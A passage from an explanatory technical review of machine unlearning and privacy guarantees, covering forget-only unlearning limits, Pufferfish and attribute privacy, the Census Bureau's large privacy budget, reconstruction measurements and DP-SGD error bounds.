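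The result is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. It concerns noise added to answers, and Brimhall and colleagues say it doesn't necessarily apply to noise added during training. It also assumes no fixed limit on the number of queries. They leave open whether a method that does substantial computation in response to a request could do better.

### Removal without the original data

Many unlearning methods for language models, such as gradient ascent on the documents to forget, use only those documents and the trained model. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that this information may not be enough for unlearning.

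A learner might keep only the smallest positive example it has seen. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3, 5 and 8, and another has them at 3, 9 and 12. Both give the model "3". If someone asks to delete the 3, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. The removal method receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

Radić and colleagues prove that for the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, no useful method of this kind can meet a version of the ε guarantee with any fixed finite ε. A learner can avoid the problem by storing more information about its training data, but that works against the purpose of removing data. To support up to m deletions, learners like the one in the example must store at least on the order of m times as much information as ordinary training keeps.

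These proofs cover simple learners and removal methods that must work on every possible dataset, so they don't show that removal from a language model has to fail. Given these proofs, though, a developer who claims a certificate for gradient ascent needs to explain where the missing information comes from.

### Protecting a property instead of a record

Some privacy definitions protect specified secrets instead of individual records. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proposed the best known, Pufferfish, in 2012. The data holder lists pairs of statements that an attacker shouldn't be able to tell apart, such as "this patient had a chest tube" and "this patient did not". The data holder also lists the probability distributions that might have produced the data. A release satisfies Pufferfish if, for every listed pair and distribution, the probability of any output changes by a factor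 of at most e^ε when one statement replaces the other.

The likelihood ratio for a concept is a special case with one pair of statements and one distribution. Attribute privacy, which Wanrong Zhang, Olga Ohrimenko and Rachel Cummings proposed in 2020, applies the idea to whole datasets. It can hide a property of the data, such as the share of a hospital's patients who had tubes, or a property of the population the data came from. Ordinary differential privacy would let readers estimate that share accurately, since no single patient affects it much.

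The guarantee holds only if the true distribution is on the list. Suppose an engineer releases zs, assuming that s is a fair coin flip independent of z. Under that assumption, ε = 0. But if s is actually +1 for 90% of patients, zs matches z 90% of the time. The ratio is then 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the true ε is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the engineer could not detect the mistake from the released file.

In principle, Pufferfish suits hazardous knowledge better than differential privacy does. The pair of statements could be two possible answers to a dangerous question, much as Deeb and Roger asked whether a model's weights would differ if the World Health Organization had been founded a year later. But the developer would need to say how the whole training set would have differed if the other answer were true, including every textbook, forum post and passing remark that depends on it. Developers can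 do this for invented facts that they plant in the data. For a real fact about a pathogen, nobody has a distribution over training sets that is reliable enough to support a certificate.

### Large budgets in practice

Organisations that adopt differential privacy often choose much larger values of ε than the theory seems to call for. The US Census Bureau moved to it after finding that household swapping gave less protection than intended. But *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* explains that the 2020 tables had to remain accurate enough for states to redraw voting districts and for others to check those districts for racial discrimination. For the redistricting tables, the Bureau set a total ε of about 19.6, with a tiny δ.

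A factor of e^19.6 is about 325 million. Confidence in a guess could rise from one in a million to 99.7% without breaking the guarantee, so the guarantee limits almost nothing in the worst case.

The worst case may be far from what any attacker can do, because the total privacy budget adds up the largest possible leak from every table. Measurements suggest that large budgets still stop some attacks. When Abowd and colleagues ran the census reconstruction on data protected by the newer system, the attack was about as accurate for the exposed minority as proportional guessing.

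Golob and colleagues measured reconstruction from six differentially private generators of synthetic records, with ε from 0.1 to 1,000. Attackers recovered steadily less as ε fell below about 10. Raising ε from 10 to 1,000 changed the reconstruction score by about one point out of 100 for most generators, and by at most about 3.5 for any. They attribute this levelling off to the generators, which are too simple to reproduce individual records closely. At those settings the protection comes from the generators' limitations, so a more flexible generator with the same ε might leak more.

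Margaryan and Gupta (2026), in *Ball Differential Privacy*, keep ε small but narrow what the guarantee covers. It applies when one record replaces a similar one, within a chosen distance in the embedding space. An attacker can then learn roughly what a hidden record looks like but not its details. This narrower guarantee requires less noise. In tests on seven collections of embeddings with ε = 2, classifiers at one choice of distance were between 0.6 and 36.5 percentage points more accurate than with the standard guarantee.

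The narrower guarantee may not cover the concept being erased. It doesn't protect a record's class label, and it would hide a chest tube encoded in the embedding only if patients with and without tubes were closer together than the chosen distance.

Bourne and Allison (2026) address the worry about large privacy budgets with a proof in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*. They consider models trained with DP-SGD, the usual method for neural networks, which limits each example's influence on every training step and adds noise. They assume an attacker who sees the weights at every step and knows all the other training records and the distribution the records came from. They calculate the most bits training can reveal about one record and compare that with the uncertainty about the record beforehand. If training reveals much less than the attacker would need, any reconstruction must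 have at least a certain average error. On four image collections, including celebrity photographs, this minimum error stayed above zero even for some values of ε above 10.

A differential privacy guarantee is better evidence than a failed attack because it covers attacks nobody has tried. But it protects pictures better than it protects concepts. A photograph contains so much detail that ten leaked bits leave most of it unknown, whereas one bit is enough to reveal whether a patient had a chest tube.
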